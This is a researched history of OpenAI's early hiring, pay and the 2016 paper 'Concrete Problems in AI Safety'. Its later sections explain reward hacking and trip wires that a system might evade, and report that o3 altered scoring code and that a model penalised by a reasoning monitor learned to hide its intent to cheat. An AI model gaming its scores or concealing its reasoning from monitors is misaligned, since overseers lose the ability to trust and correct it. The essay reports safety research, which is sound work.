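Brockman contradicted him the following week, testifying that he himself had been in charge of getting Sutskever to agree, according to Local News Matters. Sutskever would commit to leaving Google and then "waver", and the two talked about it several times. As the launch approached, Brockman pressed him for an answer, and Sutskever agreed in a last-minute text message.

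Musk and Brockman both had an interest in the answer. Musk's case depended on his having created a charity that others then took over, and it sounded more convincing the more he had done to create it. Brockman was defending himself, and credit among the founders had been sensitive since 2017, when they negotiated over a for-profit company. In one proposal, Musk would have received just over half of the shares, and Brockman and Sutskever 11 percent each. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Altman told the jury he had been "extremely uncomfortable" with Musk's demand for complete control.

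The emails fit Brockman's account of the last step. Musk would not have asked for a "solid" yes unless Sutskever had already given a less solid one, which is the wavering Brockman described. Musk had to ask Altman for the answer, so he cannot have obtained it himself. Altman did not say who had, but a text message to Brockman shortly before 12:15 would fit Altman's reply very well.

Brockman's claim to have done most of the persuading is harder to check. He was working on the project full time, and Field and Lopatto (2026), who followed the trial for The Verge, report that he said Altman was around much more than Musk in the early days. But Musk did offer to make calls, and any persuading he did by phone would not appear in the emails. He had met Sutskever at the dinner, and his promise of money gave the lab a chance of surviving against Google. Altman had wanted Musk's public support for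 recruiting since June.

Musk probably made OpenAI a more credible place to go, and Brockman probably secured Sutskever's decision to join. Sutskever would know better than either of them who won him over, but neither Reuters nor Chat GPT Is Eating the World reports any testimony from him about it.

### Musk's break with Larry Page

Musk connects the hiring of Sutskever with the end of his friendship with Larry Page. Fortune (2023) described Sutskever as a big reason the two were no longer friends, years after a "pivotal battle" to recruit him. Fortune (2026) reported that at the trial Musk traced OpenAI itself to a single insult from an earlier argument, in which he said Page called him "specieist". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Page used the word because Musk put the survival of humanity above that of AI. Musk added that Google at the time had all the money, computers and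 talent for AI.

The argument is supposed to have caused the founding of OpenAI, and the hiring is supposed to have ended the friendship. But The New York Times has quoted Musk as calling the insult "the last straw", which would mean that the friendship was over, or nearly over, before Sutskever left Google. Musk may have meant that the hiring ended a friendship the argument had already damaged. Page does not appear to have given a public account of either event.

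The date of the argument matters more. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates it to 2013, early enough to have turned Musk against Google before OpenAI existed. The New York Times dates it to Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015. By then Altman had proposed the lab, and Musk had agreed to the outline on 24 June. If the Times is right, the argument could have made Musk more determined but could not have given him the idea.

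Whichever date is right, the first known proposal came from Altman. In his post, written long before the lawsuit, Brockman also said that Altman was considering a lab at YC before the dinner with Musk. In the emails of May, June and December 2015, neither Altman nor Musk mentions Page. They write about Google as a company and, increasingly, about DeepMind. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

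Sutskever came to share at least part of this fear. In September 2017 he and Brockman wrote to Musk that they too were worried about DeepMind's Demis Hassabis creating a dictatorship with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a very broad range of work. They were objecting to Musk's own demand for control at the time, so they had a tactical reason to stress common ground with him. They also wrote this almost two years after Sutskever left Google Brain, and Hassabis ran DeepMind, not Google Brain.

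## Whether pay, mission or frustration moved researchers out of Google

Google could outbid OpenAI, and tried to for Sutskever, so money cannot have drawn him away. But pay still mattered, since OpenAI gave its two most prominent recruits from Google Brain, Sutskever and Ian Goodfellow, several times its standard salary. OpenAI's founders preferred to credit the mission. That explanation fits what some recruits gave up, but it fits Goodfellow poorly, because he went back to Google after about a year. Frustration with Google is the explanation with the least evidence, at least for departures in 2015 and 2016.

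### OpenAI's offers in February 2016

Most of the pay figures come from an email Brockman sent Musk on 21 February 2016, during OpenAI's first round of full-time hiring after the launch. By then OpenAI had raised the founding team's pay from an initial offer of $175,000 a year to $275,000, in return for their promise to ignore counteroffers. New recruits would get $175,000 and a target bonus of $125,000, which a performance review could reduce to nothing or raise far above the target.

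Recruits could take the bonus as stock in YC or in Musk's rocket company SpaceX. YC stock would be impossible to sell for about eight years, so OpenAI took 20 percent off its value for each year of waiting. After eight such cuts, a dollar of later value counts as 0.8^8 dollars today, or about 17 cents. Stock that OpenAI counted as a $125,000 bonus would therefore have to be worth

$125,000 / 0.8^8 = $125,000 / 0.1678 ≈ $745,000

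by the time its owner could sell it. Brockman rounded this to "$750k". He remarked that the larger number "sounds a lot more impressive", though the stock was hard to value exactly.

This method made the offer look somewhat better. Taking off a fifth for each year is the same as assuming growth of 25 percent a year, because 1 / 0.8 is 1.25. If Brockman had divided by 1.2 for each year, the more usual way to apply a 20 percent discount, the later value would have been about $537,000. Either way, the recruit carried the risk that YC's investments would do badly, while Google's employees could sell their shares as soon as they vested.

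Brockman also listed what other companies were paying or offering. The table compares some of his figures, and Google's offer to Sutskever, which became public later, with what OpenAI paid the same people in 2016.

| Person | Pay or offer elsewhere, per year | Pay from OpenAI in 2016, without benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | $6 million (Google's offer, by his testimony) | $900,000 salary, $1 million bonus |
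| Ian Goodfellow | $165,000 cash and $600,000 stock (Google) | $208,243 salary from March, $600,000 bonus |
| John Schulman | $250,000 (DeepMind's offer) | $275,000 salary |
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million (Facebook's verbal offer) | No more than about $173,000 |

The figures for OpenAI come from its tax return for 2016, which is available on Siviq, a site that republishes the returns of American non-profits. Zaremba's figure is inferred from his absence from the return's list of the five best-paid employees other than officers and key staff, which non-profits have to provide. The lowest-paid person on the list earned $172,917, well below the founding team's rate, so OpenAI probably paid Zaremba for only part of the year. Facebook never put its offer to him in writing, but even if it had paid only half of what it mentioned, Zaremba gave up a great deal of money.

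Other people hesitated over the pay. Andrew Tulloch, an engineer earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, was "very close to saying yes" but worried about such a large pay cut. Brockman thought OpenAI might also have lost an intern because it paid $9,000 a month, against roughly $11,000 at Google. But he also reported that Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash, and said he didn't think "anyone good" was accepting. If he was right, a high salary was not enough to attract the best researchers, though he was not a neutral judge of who was good.

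Musk replied the next day that OpenAI should "go higher" and do whatever it took to hire the best people, even if that meant revisiting the pay of those already there.

### What OpenAI paid Sutskever

Sutskever's pay didn't follow the standard offer because he was one of Brockman's three special cases, along with Brockman himself and Trevor Blackwell, another member of the founding team. Sutskever received $1,912,282 in 2016, including benefits, about eleven times the $175,000 in the offer letter. But Brockman took $175,000 and no bonus, which was $100,000 less than the founding team's rate.

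Google's $6 million offer was therefore about three times what Sutskever earned in his first full year at OpenAI, not the 34 times implied by the offer letter. He still gave up roughly $4 million a year, if Google's offer covered similar kinds of pay.

Sutskever said much the same long before the trial. The tax return attracted little notice until April 2018, when *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* (Metz, 2018) reported the two largest payments. Teslarati quoted Sutskever's response that he had "turned down offers for multiple times the dollar amount I accepted at OpenAI" and that others had done the same. He named no company or figure, but an offer of three times his OpenAI pay fits the remark. He said this eight years before he testified, and before Musk had sued, which makes his testimony about the $6 million more credible.

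It is less clear what Sutskever expected to earn when he committed to OpenAI on 11 December 2015. The return covers 2016, and OpenAI could have raised his pay after Musk's message that February. If so, he had accepted an even larger pay cut than the return suggests. If OpenAI had promised him close to $2 million from the start, both options paid very well, and other considerations could more easily have decided his choice.

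OpenAI acted as though money mattered. In 2016 it spent $7.1 million on pay and benefits and reported 52 employees. Sutskever and Goodfellow, the two recruits from Google Brain, together received almost 39 percent of that sum, more than the $2.3 million OpenAI spent on cloud computing.

### Why Goodfellow came and went

Goodfellow was best known for inventing generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces fake images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Brockman called him "the best person on Brain" and expected Google to fight to keep him. Goodfellow had told OpenAI that money was not his main concern, but that the Bay Area was expensive and he wanted to be sure he could buy a house.

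The tax return suggests that OpenAI took the point about the house seriously. Goodfellow's salary of $208,243 is almost exactly nine months' pay at $275,000 a year, the founding team's rate, which fits a start in late March. His $600,000 bonus exactly equals the value of the stock Google had been giving him each year, so OpenAI probably replaced that stock with cash. If so, his first-year package was worth $875,000, compared with $765,000 at Google, and he took no pay cut unless Google had made him a better offer to stay. Brockman expected such an offer, but there is no record of one.

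He stayed for about a year, then spent two more at Google before moving to Apple, according to 9to5Google's *Apple ML exec that left over in-person work policy joining Alphabet’s DeepMind* (2022).

The most specific explanation for Goodfellow's return to Google is second-hand. Someone who had asked him in person wrote in an online discussion that OpenAI had many researchers in reinforcement learning but few who worked on GANs. The people he worked with every day, by video call, were all at Google Brain, so he went back to join them. The writer called the decision logistical, not philosophical. Another online commenter thought Google's researchers were more interested than OpenAI's in the security of deep learning. The two explanations are compatible, since both say he went where more people shared his interests.

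His publications offer some support. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, by Abadi, Chu and colleagues, presents a way of training networks that limits how much they can reveal about any one person's data. It lists Goodfellow at OpenAI and his six coauthors at Google. This is only one project, and he may have begun it before he left, but it shows that the move had separated him from people he worked with.

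Goodfellow later summarised his career in *Spotlight on our Alumni*, an interview for Mila, the Montreal AI institute that grew out of his old university laboratory. He named five collaborators from his work on security and privacy, and described leading Google Brain's "Red Team", which studied attacks on machine learning. He did not mention OpenAI. People leave short jobs out of such summaries for many reasons, so the omission is weak evidence about how he felt about his year there.

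In the same interview, Goodfellow said he had worried about the misuse of AI since he was a teenager, and that he later joined DeepMind because it had published work on controlling nuclear fusion, which he hoped would help with climate change. A mission could evidently influence where he chose to work, but in 2017 OpenAI's mission did not outweigh having the right colleagues, and he seems to have had no objection to Google that ruled out going back.

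### Amodei's ten months at Google Brain

Amodei had the chance to join OpenAI at the start but chose Google Brain. The technology newsletter Big Technology reported in a 2025 profile that he considered joining OpenAI after the Rosewood dinner but "felt unsure about the fledgling organization". He left Google Brain after ten months. In Amodei and Midha's *Improving AI* (2023), an interview with an early backer of Anthropic, he rounded his time there to a year and gave no reason for leaving.

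Amodei arrived at Google ten months before the middle of 2016, in the late summer or early autumn of 2015, soon after the dinner. OpenAI's founders were still discussing a name in late November and had not yet announced a budget, so he was comparing a well-funded laboratory with one that was still only a plan. He had joined Andrew Ng's new laboratory at Baidu in November 2014, and by Big Technology's account it fell apart amid fights over who controlled its technology and resources. That experience may have made him cautious about another new venture, although he has not said so.

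Amodei's sister Daniela had worked with Brockman at Stripe and introduced the two men. She must have done so by the summer of 2015, when Brockman was asking Amodei what to read about deep learning. Knowing a founder made it easy for Amodei to join OpenAI later, but it did not persuade him the first time.

The only suggestion that Google frustrated Amodei is a phrase in Big Technology, which describes him as "stuck in large-company morass". The words are the reporter's, but they may well reflect something Amodei said, since the profile draws on more than two dozen conversations, including an interview with him. However, it contains no complaint by him about Google and no example of a project the company blocked. By 2025 he also had reason to be tactful, because Google had invested $3 billion in Anthropic.

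A simpler explanation for Amodei's move is that OpenAI had become a much less risky choice. By the summer of 2016 it had a staff, money and a research programme, and Sutskever and Goodfellow had both moved there. It was also ready to hire people specifically to work on safety. OpenAI listed "building a safety team" among its 2016 accomplishments in its tax return, and Amodei went to work on safety when he arrived. He had become interested in the subject at Google and helped write a paper on it there, so he could already study it and publish on it without leaving. But OpenAI could offer him more say in how much of the laboratory's work would be on safety.

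Neither Big Technology nor Amodei mentions pay in connection with the move. Mission therefore seems the most likely of the three explanations in his case, though the main evidence for it is the work he chose next. His doubts in 2015 appear to have been about whether the organisation would succeed, and they were weaker a year later.

### Mission, opportunity and the researchers who stayed

Sutskever gave the clearest statement against frustration as a motive. In his interview with the University of Toronto, he told Haikara that he had been "very happy at the Google Brain team" and that leaving was "an extremely difficult decision". He said the team was doing very well and that he would have taken no risk by staying. People tend to be polite about former employers in alumni magazines, but he went further than politeness required, and his account fits the wavering that Brockman later described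 in court.

Sutskever and Amodei had left Google, and Goodfellow had left for the first time, before the transformer was introduced in 2017. Google's slowness with the design, which Big Technology observes the company "mostly sat on", therefore cannot have caused those departures.

In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) described joining Google Brain in 2018 as "a dream job" and the group as by far the best place for open research. He left for Anthropic seven years later, and the most important change he named was Brain's merger into DeepMind. His account suggests that Google Brain still attracted researchers well after OpenAI opened, and that people's reasons for leaving changed when the group did.

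Mission is a better explanation for the early moves, but it is difficult to separate from opportunity. Sutskever was one of many research scientists at Google, while at OpenAI he directed the research and had a say in who joined. Someone who cared nothing for the benefit of humanity might have given up $4 million a year for that role, and someone who fully believed in the mission would have done the same, so the pay reported in a tax return can't distinguish the two motives. The evidence for mission in particular is the founders' own statements, most of them made while recruiting others or defending themselves in court.

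Pay generally seems to have worked as a threshold. OpenAI did not have to match Google's best offer, but it had to pay enough that people could afford to act on their other reasons, which took a great deal of money for its most sought-after recruits. Once an offer met that threshold, they chose based on the work, the colleagues and the role they would have. Sutskever's departure from Google and Goodfellow's return to it both fit this pattern.

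This conclusion rests on a handful of people, nearly all of whom left. Those who stayed at Google have given few accounts of why, as people seldom explain in public why they turned down a job. In his email, Brockman describes Alex Graves, one of the two scientists OpenAI most wanted, only as "a DeepMind loyalist", and doesn't indicate what DeepMind paid him or whether he had ever considered moving.

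Relying on interviews with researchers who left could seriously distort the account of their motives. If Google's counteroffers had persuaded nine out of ten researchers considering OpenAI to stay, the tenth would still have left for less money and given interviews about the mission. Anyone relying on those interviews would conclude that money rarely swayed researchers. Google's records of its offers and who accepted them would be the best evidence of how often money worked.

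## What the 2016 safety problems paper said and how it was written

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the paper that Amodei and Olah led at Google Brain, is about accidents, which Amodei and colleagues define as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of a system built for a particular task. The definition excludes deliberate misuse, such as a criminal training a program to break into websites. Amodei and colleagues also set aside privacy, fairness and the effects of AI on jobs, although they thought all of these deserved research.

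"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong. A designer may choose the wrong objective (the quantity that training pushes a system to maximise), and then the system does harm even if it learns perfectly. Or the designer may be able to recognise a good result, but checking takes so much effort that the system has to extrapolate from a few examples. A system with a sound objective may also do harm because it is still learning or because its training data were poor.

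The authors drew five research problems from these causes and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. Amodei called the robot "kind of a parable" in a podcast interview that August, which Conn (2016) published in *Transcript*. Olah described the problems on Google's research blog as "minor issues today", but the authors expected them to get worse as reinforcement learning spread, machines worked in more complicated surroundings and people supervised them less. Unlike a faulty speech recogniser, which produces a bad transcript, a faulty factory controller can do damage before anyone steps in.

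### Side effects

Suppose the robot earns points only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the shortest path. Knocking over the vase loses no points, so the robot will do it if that saves even a little time. The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but a room contains too many breakable things to list.

Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested a general penalty for changing the environment, which they called an impact regularizer. In its simplest form, the robot would maximise

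score = R − λD

where R is the reward for the task, D measures how much the robot has changed its surroundings, and λ (lambda) is a weight that the designer chooses.

To see how the penalty works, suppose the route through the vase earns 10 points and the slower route around it earns 8. Let D be the number of things that differ from how they would have been if the robot had stood still. Going through the vase gives D = 3, because the box has moved, the vase is broken and the floor is wet. Going around it gives D = 1, because only the box has moved.

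| Robot's choice | R | D | Score if λ = 0 | Score if λ = 1.5 | Score if λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 10 | 3 | 10 | 5.5 | −17 |
| Around the vase | 8 | 1 | 8 | 6.5 | −1 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty the robot breaks the vase, and with a penalty weight λ of 1.5 it goes around it. The choice changes when λ passes 1, because 10 − 3λ then falls below 8 − λ. If λ is above 8, the robot scores best by leaving the box where it is, so it causes no damage but doesn't do its task.

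D is hard to define. If the designers forget to count the wet floor, the route through the vase makes only two changes and scores 7 at a weight of 1.5, so the robot breaks the vase. Measuring change from the room's original state would be worse, since the robot could then improve its score by stopping people from moving anything. Comparing with what would happen if the robot stood still avoids that problem, but standing still can be harmful, for instance when the robot is halfway through carrying something heavy. A spinning fan could also count as constant change or as no change, depending on how the robot's software represents the room.

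### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can stop looking, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes.

The authors thought such failures had general causes beyond careless design. Sensors show only part of the world, so designers end up rewarding what the sensors show. A measure that normally tracks good work can also stop tracking it once a system maximises it, which economists call Goodhart's law. For example, a robot may use more bleach when it cleans more, but if it is rewarded for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Something physical, such as a sensor or a chip, also has to compute the reward, and a sufficiently capable machine could tamper with it.

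Some of the examples were real. In one experiment the authors cite, an automated search meant to produce a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

The authors suggested ten defences against reward hacking. One is the trip wire, a loophole that designers leave open on purpose and watch. A system with the right goals would have no reason to use it, so if a system uses it, the designers know something is wrong and can shut the system down. But a trip wire only detects hacking, and the authors warned that a capable enough system might "see through" the trap, avoid it and do less obvious harm elsewhere.

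### Scalable oversight

The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones. It could get this right by asking everyone in the office about every object, but Amodei told Conn's listeners that people might as well do the cleaning themselves in that case. Guessing is hard because an object's value can change, as when a concert ticket becomes rubbish the day after the concert.

The proposed remedy is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system sees its true reward on only a small share of its attempts but has to do well on all of them. It can fill the gaps by learning what predicts the reward. If the true reward is a person's detailed inspection, the robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" is a good substitute, and that visible dirt is a rougher one that is easy to check. The authors suggested an easy first experiment that would reveal the reward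 on a random 10 percent of attempts at a simple balancing task and test whether the system learns nearly as fast as it would if it saw every reward. Amodei, Christiano and others, including Schulman's colleagues at OpenAI, tried a related method with human judgements in 2017.

A predicted reward is still only a stand-in, and a system can hack it like any other. The authors hoped that real inspections, even rare ones, would keep a system from benefiting by hiding a mess under the rug, but this works only if the inspectors look there.

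### Safe exploration

A system that learns by trial and error has to try things without knowing what will happen. In a video game it can lose only points, but a cleaning robot that experiments with ways of mopping might put a wet mop into an electrical socket.

Designers can rule out the dangers they know about, for example by programming a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too near the ground. This works poorly for a system that runs a power grid, which can fail in more ways than anyone could list in advance. Among other remedies, Amodei and colleagues suggested letting the system make its mistakes in a simulation and then act more cautiously in the real world. But simulators leave things out, so the system would probably still have to explore in the real world, where it would be least prepared for the dangers the simulator had missed.

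### Distributional shift

Distributional shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and the ones it encounters later. For example, a cleaning robot trained in factories may use harsh chemicals in an office or wash the office pets with soap. The system may also fail to detect anything unusual, which is worse than the mistakes themselves.

Amodei knew the problem from working on speech recognition at Baidu. In Conn's interview he recalled that a recogniser trained on clear recordings of unaccented American speakers did terribly with accents or background noise. He also mentioned that Google's photo software had labelled people of colour as gorillas, which he attributed partly to training images that were mostly of white people. The software should have detected that the input was unfamiliar and been more cautious.

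A statistical remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that resemble the new situation. If p₀(x) is how often an input x occurred in training and p\*(x) is how often it will occur in use, each example gets the weight

p\*(x) / p₀(x)

Suppose 10 of 1,000 training recordings are noisy, but half of the recordings the system processes in use will be. Each noisy recording then gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.01 = 50 and each clear one a weight of about 0.505, so the 10 noisy recordings count for as much as the 990 clear ones. Anything odd about those 10 will badly distort the result, and if the training set had no noisy recordings, weighting could not help. The method also assumes that the right output for a given input is the same in both settings. The authors worried more about this assumption, because nobody can test it without correct answers from the new setting, and a system that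 relied on it when it was false could fail without warning.

### How Amodei and Olah got the paper written

In the founders' conversation that Anthropic published, Amodei said the paper was his way of putting off another project, which he has since forgotten. He and Olah sat next to each other at Google Brain. People usually discussed AI safety abstractly, and the two decided to write down some open problems in terms of the machine learning of the day.

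Amodei had given a more serious account in 2016. He told Conn that he had looked for earlier research on the failures that worried him and found it scattered across the literature, often tied to one application. Much of it predated the recent advances in neural networks. He wanted to collect this work in one place and add an agenda for what to do next. The two accounts are compatible, but the earlier one is better evidence because he gave it within months of writing the paper.

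Olah recalled the paper as a "kind of political project". (The transcript has no speaker labels, but Amodei had just said "Chris knows the story", so the next speaker was almost certainly Olah.) The aim was to collect problems that people already agreed were reasonable, and then to find credible authors at several institutions. Olah also canvassed the 20 researchers at Google Brain.

The author list and acknowledgements fit this recollection. The authors from outside Google were Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. The acknowledgements name 29 people, including Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado, two of Google Brain's founders, as well as Goodfellow and DeepMind's Shane Legg. Sutskever, by then at OpenAI, gave detailed feedback. However, the acknowledgements do not show how many of these people needed persuading.

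Earlier in 2016, Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers to talk about the risks of advanced AI, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and 25 agreed. Most had not thought much about the subject but were generally supportive, and the funder met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected. The sample probably leans towards the sympathetic, because a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. Even so, the conversations suggest that Olah was dealing with indifference more than hostility.

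Google and OpenAI both announced the paper. Christiano and Brockman wrote OpenAI's notice, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), which is dated 21 June, a day before Olah's post for Google. They described the paper as "led by Google Brain researchers" and acknowledged that many of the problems were "not new". OpenAI was already building some of the problems into Gym, its collection of practice environments for reinforcement learning. The two laboratories were publishing safety research together six months after Google had bid against OpenAI for Sutskever.

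### Ideas from outside Google

Most of the paper's ideas came from earlier work, which Amodei and colleagues cited. They credited Stuart Armstrong's 2012 work on AI with a "reduced impact" in their discussion of side effects. Their discussion of reward hacking drew on a 2011 paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau about a "delusion box", a device that lets a learning agent distort its own perceptions so that it seems to be earning a high reward. Safe exploration already had a large literature, and the methods for distributional shift came mainly from statistics and economics.

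The paper drew on earlier writing by Christiano and Steinhardt, neither of whom worked at Google. This is clearest in the section on scalable oversight, where the authors say in a footnote that their discussion of semi-supervised reinforcement learning "draws heavily" on an informal essay by one of them, which appeared on Christiano's blog, *AI Control*. They also credit that blog and a June 2015 essay by Steinhardt with inspiring other parts of the paper.

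The paper did draw on Google's own research, including Goodfellow's work on inputs that fool neural networks and an article by Google engineers on why machine learning systems are hard to maintain. It also cites Olah's early work on visualising networks, but only under "transparency", one of the related subjects outside the five problems. It therefore covers interpretability, the field Olah went on to lead, only briefly.

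Some of the money came from outside Google. Christiano had a grant from the Future of Life Institute and did less than half of his work on the paper as a contractor, partly at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy paid for part of the institute's grant programme and Elon Musk paid for most of it, so Musk was indirectly supporting a Google Brain paper while funding OpenAI, a rival to Google.

Open Philanthropy was connected to the paper more through its authors than through funding. In 2013, two years before Amodei joined Google, he and Steinhardt went with Holden Karnofsky to discuss strategy with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of very advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists both men as its scientific advisers at a time when Amodei was still at Baidu. When the paper came out, Karnofsky published a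 notice recommending it and disclosed that four of the six authors were "friends and technical advisors" of the organisation.

Before the paper appeared, Open Philanthropy had published its own list of technical challenges. The list included three of the paper's five problems in slightly different words: systems that seize control of their rewards, systems whose actions have unreasonably wide effects, and systems that meet inputs unlike their training data. Open Philanthropy had drawn it up with help from technical advisers it did not name. If they included Amodei and Steinhardt, the list may well have come from the people who were writing the paper. The overlap shows that the ideas were circulating in this group, but it doesn't show that Open Philanthropy had them first.

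The public argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, influenced the paper mostly because the authors wanted to avoid it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a very powerful AI with a badly chosen goal could wipe out humanity, and gave the example of a factory system that converts the Earth into paperclips. In 2015 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for research on making AI beneficial. Many researchers thought such concern was premature, including Andrew Ng, who compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

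Amodei had read Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the subject, and found them thought-provoking. He told Conn that his disagreement with them was "more tactical". He wanted to study failures that researchers could reproduce and test. He expected the lessons to carry over to Bostrom's scenarios, which he saw as side effects and reward hacking in a far more powerful system. The paper takes the same approach, citing Bostrom's critics on the danger of speculation, then arguing that a milder form of the problem Bostrom described should be taken seriously.

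### Reception and Olah's later judgement

The plan worked well with the press. Most coverage was respectful, though Gizmodo joked that Google's engineers had chosen a cleaning robot "and not a sentient superintelligence that wants to enslave us". In *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems*, eWeek presented the paper as a second sign that Google was taking the risks seriously, alongside DeepMind's recent work with Oxford researchers on a "kill switch".

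People who already worked on AI safety were enthusiastic about the paper, but many of them had some connection with it. Krakovna, who called it a milestone, had given the authors detailed feedback. The Future of Life Institute, which had given Christiano his grant, published a newsletter that called it "a very promising new AI safety research agenda".

Praise from Oren Etzioni means more because he was a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI. Amodei told Conn that Etzioni had described the authors in the press as "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought critics like Etzioni had objected mainly to vagueness, and that the paper gave them problems a researcher could work on. Etzioni may have needed less persuading than this suggests, since a 1994 article he co-wrote, which the paper cites, had already urged researchers to find ways to stop machines from harming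 people.

Olah has since become more critical, and is the founder who doubts that the paper listed the right problems. In the conversation Anthropic published, he said it "hasn't held up that well". He still thought it had been important as "a consensus-building exercise" that showed there was something real to take seriously.

It is hard to measure how much the paper changed people's minds, because interest in AI safety was growing before it appeared. By August 2016, researchers who wanted to work on these topics were writing to Amodei, but they may have done so because he had just joined OpenAI to work on them himself.

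Olah's criticism of the problems themselves is easier to test, and a good deal of evidence supports it. A year after the paper, Amodei named transparency, which was not one of the five problems, as an area that needed more work, according to jefftk (2017) in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*. Schulman and Steinhardt later helped write a new list, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", which *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the field, cites along with the old one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, by Raji and Dobbe, compares three of the problems with real cases and finds aspects that the 2016 definitions do not adequately cover. The paper's robot example is also dated, since safety researchers now mostly study language models.

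Reward hacking, however, has turned out to be a practical problem. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 and other models had cheated on automatically scored programming tasks. Some altered the code that computed their scores, the kind of tampering the 2016 paper had described.

Oversight has also proved to be a real problem. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used a weaker model to read a stronger one's written reasoning, and it caught much of the stronger model's cheating. When they also penalised the stronger model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and often went on cheating. The 2016 authors had warned of much the same weakness in trip wires. Olah spoke before either study came out, and his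 verdict now looks too harsh for these two problems.

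## Where the six authors of the 2016 paper went

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six authors, three of whom worked at Google Brain when it appeared in June 2016. All three have since left. Five of the six have worked at OpenAI and three at Anthropic. Much of the later work on the paper's problems came from authors who had never been on Google's staff, so these figures alone don't show that Google Brain's people carried the paper's agenda to Google's competitors.

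The two lead authors, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, are the best known. Both moved to OpenAI and then helped found Anthropic. Olah leads Anthropic's research on interpretability, which was not one of the paper's five problems.

Amodei is still Anthropic's chief executive and now mostly directs other people's work. Willison (2026) quoted him on 16 August admitting that AI companies, including Anthropic, had not yet delivered on "our big promises to benefit the world". At OpenAI he worked directly on two of the five problems. He and Christiano tried out a form of scalable oversight in 2017, and in 2019 he helped publish a set of simulated environments for testing safe exploration.

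### Jacob Steinhardt

Steinhardt was at Stanford when the paper came out, and finished a doctorate there under the computer scientist Percy Liang. He then spent time at OpenAI. LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt*, a profile by the AI safety non-profit that Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, calls this a postdoc, while SCAI's *Jacob STEINHARDT*, on a Singapore government site, calls him a former research scientist there. Neither gives dates, but a postdoc comes after a doctorate, so he must have arrived well after the paper.

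Steinhardt is now an associate professor of statistics at the University of California, Berkeley. In October 2024 he launched Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that makes open-source tools for examining AI systems, and he is its chief executive. The profiles that list these posts are undated, though LawZero's cannot be older than 2025. ML Anthology's *Steinhardt, Jacob*, an index of his publications, lists a paper from a 2026 conference, so he was still active in research this year.

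According to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*, Steinhardt researches robustness (making systems work reliably on difficult or unfamiliar inputs) and reward specification (stating correctly what a system should aim for). These are close to the 2016 problems of distributional shift and reward hacking. Transluce studies reward hacking under that name. In MATS's *Transluce*, a notice from a programme that pairs junior researchers with mentors, the laboratory asked for help with AI-based tools for studying how AI agents behave. One project was a way to search large collections of agents' transcripts. This is also a kind of oversight problem, because an agent can produce far more text than anyone has time to read.

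Some of Steinhardt's recent work is on subjects the 2016 paper left out. A 2025 paper in the index is about how attackers can misuse combinations of models that are each safe alone. The 2026 paper is about interpretability, and describes training language models to explain a network's internal activity in ordinary words. He also designed MMLU, a widely used test of what language models know and can do, which doesn't measure whether they are safe.

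LawZero's profile says Steinhardt "wrote" the 2016 paper and does not mention the other five authors. Short biographies often omit co-authors, so they are poor evidence for where the paper's ideas came from.

### Paul Christiano

Christiano has worked on the paper's problems longer, and in more kinds of institution, than any other author from outside Google. In June 2016 he was a doctoral student at Berkeley and did some contract work at OpenAI. He joined its staff the following year and led alignment research there until 2021.

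Paul Christiano led the research for "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", his 2017 work with Amodei, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*. People had to judge only a small share of what the system did, a goal described in the 2016 paper under scalable oversight. The method became RLHF, and Christiano later ran the team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models.

After leaving OpenAI, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, and he describes himself on his website as its executive director. ARC works on "white-box" analysis, which explains a network's behaviour from its internal computations instead of only observing its outputs. One hope is that such explanations would predict when a model will fail under distributional shift. ARC also started ARC Evals, a project to test advanced models. The project became METR, which later reported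 the reward hacking by OpenAI's o3. Christiano was an adviser and board member at METR but has since left.

In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, his job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, mainly for abilities that could threaten national security. Much of that work concerns how hostile people might use a model, so it is further from the 2016 paper than his earlier work. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where he is now a senior technical adviser.

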